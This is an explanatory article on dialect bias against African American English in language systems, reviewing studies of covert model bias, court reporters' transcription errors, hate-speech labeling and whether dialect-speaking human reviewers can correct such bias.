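# Human review as a remedy for dialect bias in language systems, and its limits when reviewers share the bias

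## Dialect bias in language systems and what human review is meant to fix

A dialect is a systematic variety of a language that a regional, ethnic or social group shares, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Language systems (software that transcribes, classifies, scores or writes language) often treat people worse when they write or speak a dialect that lacks official standing. This is dialect bias when the content is the same and only the dialect differs. A common proposal for fixing it is human review, in which people label, rank, evaluate, approve or correct a system's inputs or outputs. Many versions of the proposal ask for community reviewers, who speak the dialect, rather than outside reviewers, who do not.

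Either kind of review helps only if the reviewers do not repeat the system's mistakes. A shared bias is an error that reviewers make in the same direction as each other, or in the same direction as the system they check.

### Dialects and the standard variety

The standard variety of a language is the one that schools, government and publishing treat as correct. This status is social and does not reflect linguistic merit. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) follows dialect through each stage of building and using a language model. Yang notes that governments and schools favor speakers of the standard variety, which gives them better economic chances.

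Most research on dialect bias in language systems concerns African American English (AAE), the varieties of English common among Black Americans but also spoken by others. Many researchers call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Not every Black American speaks it, and many who do also use standard English, depending on whom they are talking to.

Two features of AAE grammar recur in the experiments. One is habitual "be". "She be working late" means that she regularly works late, and a speaker would not use it for what she happens to be doing tonight. The standard variety has no verb form for this and needs an adverb such as "usually". The other is the dropped copula, where "is" or "are" is left out, as in "She tired" or "They outside". Speakers can drop the verb roughly where a standard speaker could shorten it to "'s" or "'re". A standard speaker says "she's tired" but never "I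 know how tired she's", and an AAE speaker likewise keeps the verb in "I know how tired she is".

Linguists call a dialect rule-governed because its speakers agree on which sentences are possible and what each one means, so people can get AAE wrong. "She working" and "She be working" mean different things, and a reader who takes both for failed attempts at "She is working" misses part of the meaning.

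### Four forms of dialect bias

The first of the four forms is misunderstanding, where a system extracts less from a dialect text than from its standard equivalent. Yang gave language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning in both standard American English and AAE. Every model family and size reasoned worse on the AAE versions. The AAE wording had not simply made the problems unrecognizable. In a separate check on other texts, Yang used a model that turns text into numerical vectors and measured how close the vectors of paired texts were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Tweets in AAE and their human rewrites in the standard variety scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents. This shows that the shared meaning can be recovered from the text, but because the check used a different model, it doesn't show that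 the reasoning models recovered it.

When the input is speech, a system can also transcribe words incorrectly before it interprets them. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the leading transcription programs get words wrong much more often for Black speakers than for white speakers. That comparison groups speakers by race, not dialect.

False flagging means wrongly classifying harmless dialect text as offensive, angry or abusive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), two of whom work at the company Tuteliq, review a decade of work on automated moderation in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They cite research in which classifiers labelled African American English (AAE) tweets offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. They argue that this happens because moderation systems classify text by its vocabulary and surface form, and ordinary AAE can share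 surface features with abuse.

The usual measure here is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags. If a filter flags 200 of 1,000 harmless AAE posts and 100 of 1,000 harmless standard posts, its false positive rates are 20% and 10%. Someone must first decide which posts are harmless, so the measure is only as sound as those decisions. A low rate also doesn't show that a filter works, since a filter that flags nothing has a rate of zero and fails to protect a community from abuse aimed at it. In tests across eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when evaluators report only false positives.

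Stereotyped judgement concerns the speaker rather than the message. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in AAE or the standard variety and asked for predictions about the speaker. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statement was in AAE. These models are now old, and GPT-2 is unlikely to be deployed to screen applicants, but the method is still in use.

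Finally, a system may interpret a dialect message correctly but answer in the standard variety. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with text by native speakers of ten varieties of English and found that the replies defaulted to standard English. The harm is less obvious here than in the other cases, because some users may well prefer a standard reply, and a bad imitation of their dialect can come across as mockery. But besides counting linguistic features, Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers evaluate the replies, and the speakers found a range of problems, including stereotyping, in the replies to non-standard varieties.

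### Overt and covert bias

Researchers also distinguish overt from covert bias. Overt bias appears when the prompt names the group, such as African Americans or "a speaker of Bavarian". Covert bias appears when the prompt contains text in the dialect but does not name the dialect or its speakers.

The standard test for covert bias uses matched pairs, which are two versions of a message with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in the standard variety. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the idea from a technique in which linguists play recordings of different dialects to listeners and ask what the speaker is like. One of their AAE texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner has "I am" for "I be". Researchers give the model each version separately and ask the same question about the speaker. Since only the dialect differs, any difference between the answers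 must come from it. Matched pairs are less realistic, however, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested unmatched texts and got highly consistent results.

"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (Hofmann et al., 2024) reports the best-known finding in this literature, a comparison of overt and covert bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes when prompts named African Americans outright. But the models produced only negative stereotypes when given text in African American English (AAE) with no racial label, and these were worse than any psychologists had recorded from people since 1933. Both models had been trained on human feedback, which can hide covert bias without removing it.

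Naming a group can also increase bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models showed bias when a text was in dialect, and more bias when the prompt stated that the person spoke one. This may be because developers have worked hard on their models' output about Black Americans and hardly at all on output about Bavarians, but that is a guess.

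In an interview for Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), Chowdhury Abdullah said that ordinary testing of outputs will miss covert bias because it sits in the probabilities a model assigns to words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible", not in the text the model writes. Abdullah worked with Rita Orji of Dalhousie University to test ten openly available models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group with one meaning in four varieties: standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). Earlier studies compared AAE only with standard American English, which left it unclear whether models were reacting to race or to prestige.

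Abdullah's explanation is right about those measurements but probably too narrow in general. Plain yes-or-no answers also show large amounts of covert bias when someone compares the answers for both halves of a matched pair. An ordinary tester has only one half, so they can't tell whether a low score for an AAE text reflects bias.

### The evidence from 2026

For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) collected such answers between January and March 2026 from 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotation means attaching labels to texts. Researchers and companies used to pay people to do this, but now they often use a language model instead. A model used this way is a language-model judge.

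Törnberg wrote 35 matched pairs of texts, each with a standard English version and an African American English (AAE) version. Fifteen pairs were short self-introductions, and twenty were confrontational or frustrated messages. To make each AAE version, Törnberg applied nine documented features of the dialect, including habitual "be", the dropped copula and "ain't", wherever the grammar allowed. The models received the texts in batches of ten, without dialect labels, and answered yes or no to one question at a time, such as whether the writer was an educated speaker. The experiment produced 144,402 answers.

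The gap for each question is the share of "yes" answers for AAE texts minus the share for standard texts, so it ranges from -1 to +1. A gap of -0.774 means about 77 fewer "yes" answers per hundred AAE texts than per hundred standard texts, not a 77% reduction.

| Question put to the models | Mean gap, AAE minus standard | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | -0.774 | 19 of 19 |
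| Educated speaker | -0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | -0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | -0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Credible message | -0.142 | 14 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The models varied widely around these averages. The gap on professional tone ranged from -0.145 in the mildest model to -0.988 in the most severe. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated the tone as professional in 94% of its answers about the standard introductions and in none of its answers about the AAE ones. It also said the writer had been in prison in 22% of its answers for AAE, but never for the standard variety.

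In a second experiment, Törnberg kept the dialect standard and varied only the name in a short biography. Black-associated names lowered the professional-tone answers by 0.009 on average and raised the share of "hireable" answers by 0.031. An auditor who checked hiring judgements with the familiar name-swapping test would have found a small advantage for Black applicants in the same models that marked AAE down by 0.305.

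The two largest gaps are weaker evidence of bias than their size suggests. "Professional tone" is partly a question about convention, and professional prose is conventionally written in the standard variety. Törnberg replies, correctly, that the penalty has no linguistic basis, but a model's ratings could still accurately reflect a social convention. The smaller gaps on "hireable" and "angry" are harder to excuse this way.

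The design may also have exaggerated the gaps. With a yes-or-no format, a moderate shift in a model's estimate reverses its answer if the shift crosses the cut-off. Törnberg's texts also contain many AAE features, and Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in response to texts with more of these features. Each batch could also mix AAE and standard texts, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more bias when they rate the two varieties together than separately. None of this casts doubt on the direction of the effect, which held in all 19 models for four of the questions.

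Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar penalty in speech, in a study for EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language technology. Speakers with American, British, Chinese and Nigerian accents read identical scripts, and models from Google and OpenAI scored them as they might in a job interview or a spoken test. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Accent bias*, for the news site GeekWire, that the American and British speakers received higher scores than the Chinese and Nigerian speakers. The models had transcribed the speech accurately, so misrecognized words do not explain the difference.

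The study concerns accent, and for the Chinese speakers probably non-native speech, so it is not direct evidence about dialect grammar. It is relevant here because it separates two faults that people tend to confuse. Better speech recognition would not help the speakers in this study.

### Where people can review

People can step in at five points between the collection of data and the decision about a particular person.

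| Review point | What the review can change |
|---|---|
| Labelling training data | The examples from which a system learns what counts as offensive, angry or correct |
| Ranking outputs | The preferences that steer a language model's later replies |
| Evaluating a finished system | Whether its developers find out about a fault before, or after, users do |
| Approving material before release | Which texts, recordings or test questions reach the public |
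| Correcting single decisions | The outcome for one person, such as a removed post or a rejected application |

These points of review differ greatly in how many writers they affect. A moderator who restores a deleted post helps one writer, while a labeller who marks a harmless AAE phrase as abusive may contribute to the deletion of thousands of future posts. Labels from crowdworkers, who are paid small sums per item online, are a known source of dialect bias. Labelling errors are also the hardest to trace afterwards, because they remain only as tendencies in a model.

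Project leaders usually check labelling with an agreement statistic, most often Cohen's kappa. It measures how often two reviewers give the same label, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how consistently two people label, not whether their labels are correct. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected if both labelled at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two outside reviewers label 100 posts, all of them harmless. Both mark the same 28 as offensive, each marks two more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 68. They agree on 96 posts. Each marks 30% as offensive, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.90. Most project teams would be very pleased with that figure, but every flag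 is a mistake, and each reviewer has a false positive rate of 30%.

To rank replies, reviewers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply that people chose. They then use its scores instead of fresh human judgements to train the language model. The preferences of a few thousand people can in this way shape replies to millions, and a preference that most reviewers share, such as one for standard English, is passed on too.

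The remaining points of review come after training and leave the model unchanged unless somebody acts on the result. The native speakers in Fleisig and colleagues' study evaluated a finished system. When people correct single decisions, they usually see a machine's verdict and may change it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on that situation, in which 528 people picked job candidates with advice from simulated language models, though it did not concern dialect.

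### The premise of the remedy

All of these arrangements rest on the premise that the reviewer sees errors the system misses, which is sometimes clearly true. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* compared how well software and human experts understood second-language English speakers. The software's accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, but the experts' accuracy did not. The samples were small (12 speakers in one data set, 60 in another) and the speech was non-native, but the result fits the premise. Human review is generally well suited to correcting misunderstandings, because a sentence like "She be working late" has a definite meaning that any AAE speaker knows.

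Reviewers have no similar way to check a stereotyped judgement. A fifteen-second introduction doesn't show whether someone is hireable, so a reviewer can only compare the machine's answer with a personal impression. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment on such impressions, in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. When the speaker used AAE instead of the standard variety, listeners judged the speaker to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy. Those listeners would have had little reason to correct a machine that gave the same verdict.

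## How reviewers misjudge a dialect they do not speak

The listeners who heard the alibi reported only their final impression of the speaker. A reviewer reaches such an impression in roughly four steps. They make out the words, work out what they mean, infer what sort of person is speaking, and apply the job's rule, such as "flag abusive messages".

Suppose a moderator hears a clip of an AAE speaker saying "I BEEN told his ass that", with heavy stress on "BEEN". The sentence means "I told him that a long time ago". The moderator can make a mistake at any of the four steps.

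| Step | A possible mistake with this clip |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the words | Hearing "Ben told his ass that" |
| Recovering the meaning | Taking it to mean "I have been told that" |
| Inferring the speaker | Deciding that the speaker is angry or uneducated |
| Applying the rule | Flagging the clip, but passing "I told him that ages ago" |

Mistakes at the first two steps are errors of comprehension, caused by gaps in the reviewer's knowledge of the dialect. A reviewer makes an error of attitude when they understand the message but judge it more harshly than the same message in the standard variety. The two kinds of error need different remedies. Goodwill is little use to a reviewer who has never come across stressed "BEEN", but they can learn about it from a glossary, a training course or a colleague who speaks the dialect. A glossary will do little to change the judgment of a reviewer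 who already understands AAE and thinks it sounds ignorant.

*Language and linguistics on trial* (Rickford and King, 2016) examines the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a speaker of AAE. She was the leading prosecution witness when George Zimmerman stood trial for killing her friend Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. A juror later said on CNN that Jeantel was not credible and often used phrases the juror had never heard. Rickford and King attribute this reaction to unfamiliarity with the dialect and prejudice against it, and to a lesser extent to Jeantel's low voice and the courtroom's poor acoustics. One trial can't show how much each cause contributed, though experiments can do somewhat better.

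### Hearing the words

Court reporters are a demanding test of the first step because their job is to take down accurately what people say in court. Their certifying organisations require 95% or 98% accuracy but do not test them on non-standard dialects, as Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testifying While Black*. The team tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, a third of the official pool. Nine native AAE speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice and had ten seconds to write it down. They also had to paraphrase it in "classroom English", which is not part of their job.

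In a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld write that the reporters got 82.9% of the words right on average and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right, and that none reached 95% on either measure. In 31% of cases the transcription changed who did something, what they did, or when or where. "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man", and "he don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood".

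The two accuracy figures together suggest that the errors were concentrated in certain sentences. If each word had an independent 82.9% chance of being right, only about a third of six-word sentences would be transcribed perfectly. The reporters transcribed well over half of the sentences perfectly, so they must have got many words wrong in others. We would expect this pattern if particular features of AAE caused the errors, though an unfamiliar accent could also make a whole sentence hard to understand.

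Poor audio is an unlikely explanation, since the reporters said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court. The lack of context may explain some of the shortfall, because certification relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, and the reporters heard only isolated sentences. But a small pilot described by Rickford and King shows that people who know the dialect can understand it without context. Six AAE speakers transcribed and paraphrased 32 AAE sentences without errors, while ten people who did not speak AAE were right 45% of the time.

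In the main study, Black court reporters did not significantly outperform white ones, and experience and education made no significant difference either. With 27 participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. Jones and Kalbfeld saw weak evidence that Black reporters coped better with the accents but still struggled with the grammar. The pilot grouped people by dialect and the main study grouped them by race, which probably explains much of why the pilot found an enormous gap and the main study found no significant one. An organisation that recruits reviewers by race, assuming they know the dialect, could easily repeat the main study's result.

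The researchers' remedy addresses comprehension. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), they want certification to test accuracy in AAE as well as the standard variety, and they oppose bringing in translators for AAE speakers.

### Recovering the meaning

A reviewer can hear every word and still misunderstand the sentence. Some of the court reporters did exactly this, and a few did the reverse, with a correct paraphrase beside a faulty transcript. On average they paraphrased only 33% of the sentences correctly. (Jones and Kalbfeld's post also puts the failures at 77%, which does not fit with that figure, but either number is far worse than the transcription score.)

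Stressed "BEEN", which linguists write as BIN, is the clearest example of a feature that listeners can hear without understanding. Beyer, Edwards and Fuller (2015), in *Misinterpretation of African American English BIN by adult speakers*, found that speakers of AAE and speakers of standard American English could hear and produce the difference between BIN and ordinary "been", but only the AAE speakers understood that BIN places an event in the distant past.

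A 1975 survey by Rickford suggests how wide the gap in understanding can be. He asked 25 Black and 25 white people four questions about sentences such as "She BIN married", which means that she has been married for a long time and still is. On the first question, 23 Black respondents and 8 white respondents were right. Fifteen Black respondents and one white respondent got all four right, and ten white respondents got all four wrong. Some features of AAE have since become far more familiar to outsiders through music and social media, so the numbers may have changed.

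BIN is hard for outsiders partly because it looks like something they know. The linguist Arthur Spears called such forms camouflage constructions. They resemble standard English and mean something else. Jones (2018), in *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension*, lists many AAE forms that outsiders misread, including these:

| AAE sentence | A likely misreading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
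| I been told you that | I have been telling you that | I told you that a long time ago |
| He stay acting stupid | He is still acting stupid | He regularly acts stupid |
| I had went to the store | I had gone there before something else happened | I went to the store |
| Don't nobody never say nothing to them | An order not to speak to them | Nobody ever says anything to them |

A moderator who made the last misreading might mistake a remark about some people's isolation for a call to shun them.

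Jones argues, from experience and a limited amount of research, that outsiders usually believe they have understood such sentences. They take the AAE for broken English, correct it in their heads and move on. If so, an "unsure" button will catch few of these errors, because the reviewer doesn't feel unsure. People who do notice a problem may have no good way to raise it. Court reporters are officially encouraged to ask for clarification but strongly discouraged from doing so in practice. When a juror at the Zimmerman trial interrupted to check what Jeantel had said, the judge told the juror not to ask questions.

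Reviewers with time and education can still misread a dialect. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal that depended on the sentence "he finna shoot me", where "finna" means "about to". The judge reasoned that without a form of "to be" nobody could tell whether the speaker meant the present or the past. But AAE lets speakers drop "is" and not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot.

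Unfamiliar vocabulary causes similar trouble, and it can also lead outsiders to miss real hostility. "Cut eye" is a look that expresses hostility or disapproval. Rickford and King report that in a 1976 survey, 33 of 35 Black respondents knew the term, compared with 4 of 35 white respondents. Speakers of the dialect may also not realise which words need explaining. When linguists in the 1960s asked about "ashy", which describes skin that looks grey and dry in winter, no Black interviewee knew that the word was generally unfamiliar to other groups. A glossary written only by dialect speakers could therefore leave out the words that outsiders most need.

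### Inferring the speaker

Reviewers also form an impression of the speaker, which can affect how they interpret the sentence. Beyer, Renirie and Andresen (2024), in *Race-relevant cues influence the processing of linguistic variation*, studied this in three experiments, each with 72 students who spoke standard American English and reported little knowledge of AAE. They wrote sentences in three versions: standard ("She is the tallest in the class"), AAE ("She the tallest in the class") and wrong in both varieties ("She am the tallest in the class").

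In the first experiment, the students read the sentences and judged whether each was plausible, meaning both grammatical and easy to understand. They rejected the AAE sentences about as often as those with real mistakes. In the second, they heard recordings by a Black speaker of AAE and a white speaker of the standard variety. This time they accepted the AAE sentences more often than those with mistakes, but still much less often than the standard ones. They also accepted the AAE sentences more often when the AAE speaker said them.

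That is a problem for text review, because people who label posts read them without hearing a voice, as the students in the first experiment did. Without a voice to suggest that a dialect is in use, "She the tallest" looks like a typing error. The comparison between reading and listening is imperfect, however, because AAE has no standard spelling and seeing any sentence in print may remind readers of school grammar. There was also only one speaker of each variety, and the AAE speaker probably read the AAE sentences more fluently.

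The third experiment is better evidence of attitude. The students heard the same recordings and chose which of two faces, one Black and one white, belonged to the speaker. They matched face to voice about 90% of the time. With the AAE speaker, they chose the Black face more often for AAE sentences than for standard ones, which a little knowledge of the dialect would explain. But they also chose it slightly more often for sentences like "She am the tallest", which knowledge of AAE can't explain because no AAE speaker would say them. The white speaker's mistakes produced no such shift. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the students associated Black speakers with incorrect English in general.

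Listeners' expectations can also change how hard they find a speaker to understand. In a 1992 experiment that Rickford and King summarise, American undergraduates all heard the same recording of a native English speaker from Ohio. Students who saw a picture of an Asian person rated the voice as more accented and harder to comprehend than students who saw a picture of a white person did.

*Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development* reports a different result from having listeners transcribe accented speech while seeing a white or an East Asian face. Listeners who spoke only one language were about 64% accurate with either face. They did better, at 69%, when they could identify the accent, although this may only mean that familiar accents are easier. Neither experiment concerns a dialect, but together they suggest that a reviewer's complaint that a speaker is "hard to understand"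 is weak evidence about what the reviewer understood. A project leader would learn much more by asking for a transcript or a paraphrase.

Listeners' attitudes toward a dialect can bias their judgment even when they probably understand the speaker. Rickford and King cite a 2002 study in which 119 people heard a suspect in a criminal case and rated him as significantly more guilty when he spoke with a Birmingham accent than with a standard British one, though there is no reason to think they misheard him.

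The Philadelphia court reporters misunderstood the dialect and were also prejudiced against its speakers. Many assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals, and many told the researchers they wished the speakers used "better" English. The reporters had produced gibberish and blamed the speakers for it. This is one way a failure of comprehension can feed prejudice, and better training might reduce both. The reporters, Black and white, said they wanted to improve.

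### Listeners who rate their own accent

Developers who compare text-to-speech programs usually ask listeners to score the quality of clips from 1 to 5, then average the scores. Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026), in *CodecMOS-Accent*, collected 19,600 sets of such ratings, partly to see whether listeners favour their own accent. They used real and synthetic speech based on 32 speakers with ten English accents. Of the 25 listeners, 19 had American accents. The study covers accent but not dialect grammar.

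The listeners scored each clip for naturalness and compared it with a reference clip, judging whether the speaker and the accent were the same.

| Scale | Own accent | Other accent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, real speech | 4.145 | 4.026 | 0.160 |
| Same speaker, real speech | 4.855 | 4.737 | 0.011 |
| Same accent, real speech | 4.831 | 4.650 | below 0.001 |
| Naturalness, all clips | 3.616 | 3.489 | below 0.001 |

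Listeners gave higher similarity scores to speakers who shared their accent, but the difference in naturalness scores for real speech was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues infer that judgements of how natural a real person sounds are fairly robust, and that listeners may be "more generous" with familiar accents on the other scales.

Both readings are open to doubt. With real speech, the clip and the reference came from the same person, so the right answer on the similarity scales was always 5. Listeners who scored their own accent higher were therefore more accurate, and the gap may show better perception of a familiar accent rather than generosity. The naturalness gap for real speech is 0.119 points, almost the same as the significant gap of 0.118 on the speaker scale and close to the naturalness gap of 0.127 for all clips, which had far more ratings. Huang and colleagues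 suggest that the naturalness gap appears in the full set because developers train most speech programs on American voices. A simpler explanation is that a small preference exists throughout and there were too few ratings of real speech to detect it. All of these gaps are small on a five-point scale.

### Applying the rule to a transcript

A transcriber who fully understands "She tired" must still decide whether to write "She tired" or "She's tired". The choice depends on the transcription rule, and if the rule is vague, transcribers may follow habits that come from neither ignorance nor hostility. Some believe they are helping the speaker by tidying up the sentence.

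Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared six transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews in African American English. Linguists familiar with the dialect made one transcript, professional transcribers made three, and speech recognition programs made two. Several members of the team worked for Rev, a transcription company. The team measured the differences by word error rate, which is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

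The human transcripts differed from each other by 10% to 20%. Most of the differences that the team could classify involved features such as "um" and false starts, and AAE grammar was the second most common source. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers tend to standardise this grammar. The company's style guide told them to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". Those two instructions conflict when a sentence drops the copula, at least for anyone who learned at school that such a sentence is ungrammatical.

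For one of the three professional transcripts, the team marked the speakers' accent as African American when ordering from Rev, hoping to get transcribers who knew the variety better. This transcript and the ordinary Rev transcript were more alike than any other pair of human transcripts. Nobody knows who the transcribers were, and some may have worked on both. But they all had the same style guide, and choosing different people may not change much if the rule stays the same.

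These choices then spread to software. Rev's speech recognition program, trained on transcripts by the same pool of people, produced output closer to Rev's human transcripts than to the others. Developers also use transcripts as the answer key when they test a program. If a speaker says "She tired" and the transcript keeps those words, a program that writes "She is tired" has made one error in two words. If the transcriber added the "is", that program scores perfectly, and one that correctly writes "She tired" is charged with an error.

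Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, could measure the effect of the dropped copula because they worked from the linguists' transcripts, which record it. They tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. Utterances with a dropped copula had higher error rates. The loss of a final consonant in words like "test" mostly caused errors only in the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. Bigger models may therefore not solve the problem soon, and developers may not notice this if their reference transcripts are standardised.

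### Judging what is offensive

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of reviewers who apply a rule about content. Its classifiers are long out of date, but it is still worth examining closely because it traced a bias from people's labels into a model and then tried to change the labels.

Sap and colleagues examined a public collection of about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They used a statistical model to estimate, from each tweet's vocabulary, the probability that it was in AAE. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at r = 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It had almost no correlation with "hate speech" (r = -0.06). In a second collection of about 100,000 tweets, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.36.

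Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier's false positive rate for the label "offensive" was 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on tweets in "white-aligned" English, whose vocabulary the model associated with white users. The second classifier's rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

The crowdworkers' labels served as the answer key here too. A flag on a harmless AAE tweet counted as correct if the workers had also marked the tweet as offensive, so 46.3% may well be too low. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for AAE. These two collections were not unusual. Sabadin and colleagues cite a separate 2019 study that trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found bias against AAE in all of them.

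Some of these misjudgments are plainly failures of comprehension. Perspective, a Google-affiliated tool trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, though the two can mean the same thing in AAE. In the larger collection, when Sap and colleagues removed tweets containing the AAE form of the n-word, which speakers often use for a friend or for any man, the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05. A note explaining the word to reviewers might have prevented much of the "hateful" problem. The correlations with "offensive" and "abusive" persisted whichever single word was removed.

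A correlation can't show that the labellers were wrong, though. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another, and they acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. The first collection also came from a search for terms on a hate speech word list, so it was not a representative sample of how people tweet.

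Their experiment gets around part of this difficulty by having different people rate the same tweets. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings of each under three conditions, with a separate group of workers for each condition. The control group of 110 saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw its likely dialect, and a third group of 81 saw the likely race of its author. Everyone answered two questions: whether the tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. "No" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The means for AAE tweets were:

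| Information shown | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Likely dialect | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings for "anyone", but only race information significantly lowered those for "you". The wording of the question affected the ratings at least as much as the information did, since the control group's mean was 0.22 higher for "anyone" than for "you". A project leader who asks whether a post could offend anyone is asking labellers to imagine the most easily offended reader, and should expect more flags.

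The experiment shows that the text alone did not determine the labels, but not that the lower ratings were more accurate. The sample deliberately included tweets from every toxicity category, and no independent judgement established which were harmless. Ratings would also have fallen if workers had simply excused everything by a Black author. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A different racial mix might not have changed the result, since *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they found AAE tweets.

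It is also unclear whether the experiment corrected workers' comprehension or their attitudes. Besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions for both informed groups told workers that certain words, and the ending "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race instructions also showed examples with the answers filled in, including a Black author's harmless joke about losing a basketball game. The fall could come from new knowledge, from worry about appearing racist, or from workers giving the answers that the instructions pointed to. Separating these would require one group that learns the word meanings with no mention of race, and another that learns only the author's race.

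## Designs that bring dialect speakers in as reviewers

A project can recruit reviewers who already speak the dialect instead of briefing outsiders about it. Projects have given these reviewers very different jobs, and the job determines how their judgements are used.

| Job | What the speakers work with | What they decide | Where the decision goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Posts in the dialect | What each post expresses | An answer key for testing software |
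| Rating | A message and a chatbot's reply | How good or how insulting the reply is | A comparison of models |
| Approving | Material that a model helped to write | Whether it is fit to publish | The release |
| Checking | A standard sentence and its dialect version | Whether the dialect version is grammatical | A score for the conversion rules, and a test set |
| Collecting | Their own speech | What to record and, in some projects, who may use it | Training data for speech recognition |

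### Labelling dialect text

Emotion detection software labels text with feelings such as anger or joy, and its uses range from sorting product reviews to hiring. Testing it requires reference labels, which depend on human judgment. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) used the judgments of AAE speakers as the reference.

The researchers began with 2.7 million tweets sent from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. A program searched each tweet for features such as habitual "be", "ain't" and the dropped copula, and combined the results into a dialect density score between 0 and 1. They then drew 875 tweets, about half of which scored at least 0.07, and divided them among twelve labellers. Three were African American and fluent in AAE, and the other nine did not speak it. For each tweet, a labeller marked seven emotions as absent, slight or strong.

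The answer key for the dialect-heavy tweets used only the three speakers' labels, while the key for the rest used everyone's. Dorn and colleagues call these labels "silver" rather than gold because such a small group can't represent a whole community.

The dialect speakers agreed with each other more than the outsiders did. Kappa for anger averaged 0.71 between pairs of speakers and 0.50 between pairs of outsiders. The outsiders also saw more disgust in the dialect-heavy tweets than the speakers did.

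The team then scored several emotion detectors against the silver labels. The popular SpanEmo detector had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on tweets with little or no AAE, which the team treated as general American English, and 60% on the dialect-heavy tweets. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger much less often, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high on the dialect-heavy tweets, and it missed joy four times as often in those tweets.

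The 60% figure is partly due to a low cut-off. SpanEmo scores how likely each emotion is to be present, and the team counted any score of 0.05 or more as a detection. A company that used a higher cut-off would get lower rates for both kinds of tweet, but not necessarily a smaller ratio between them.

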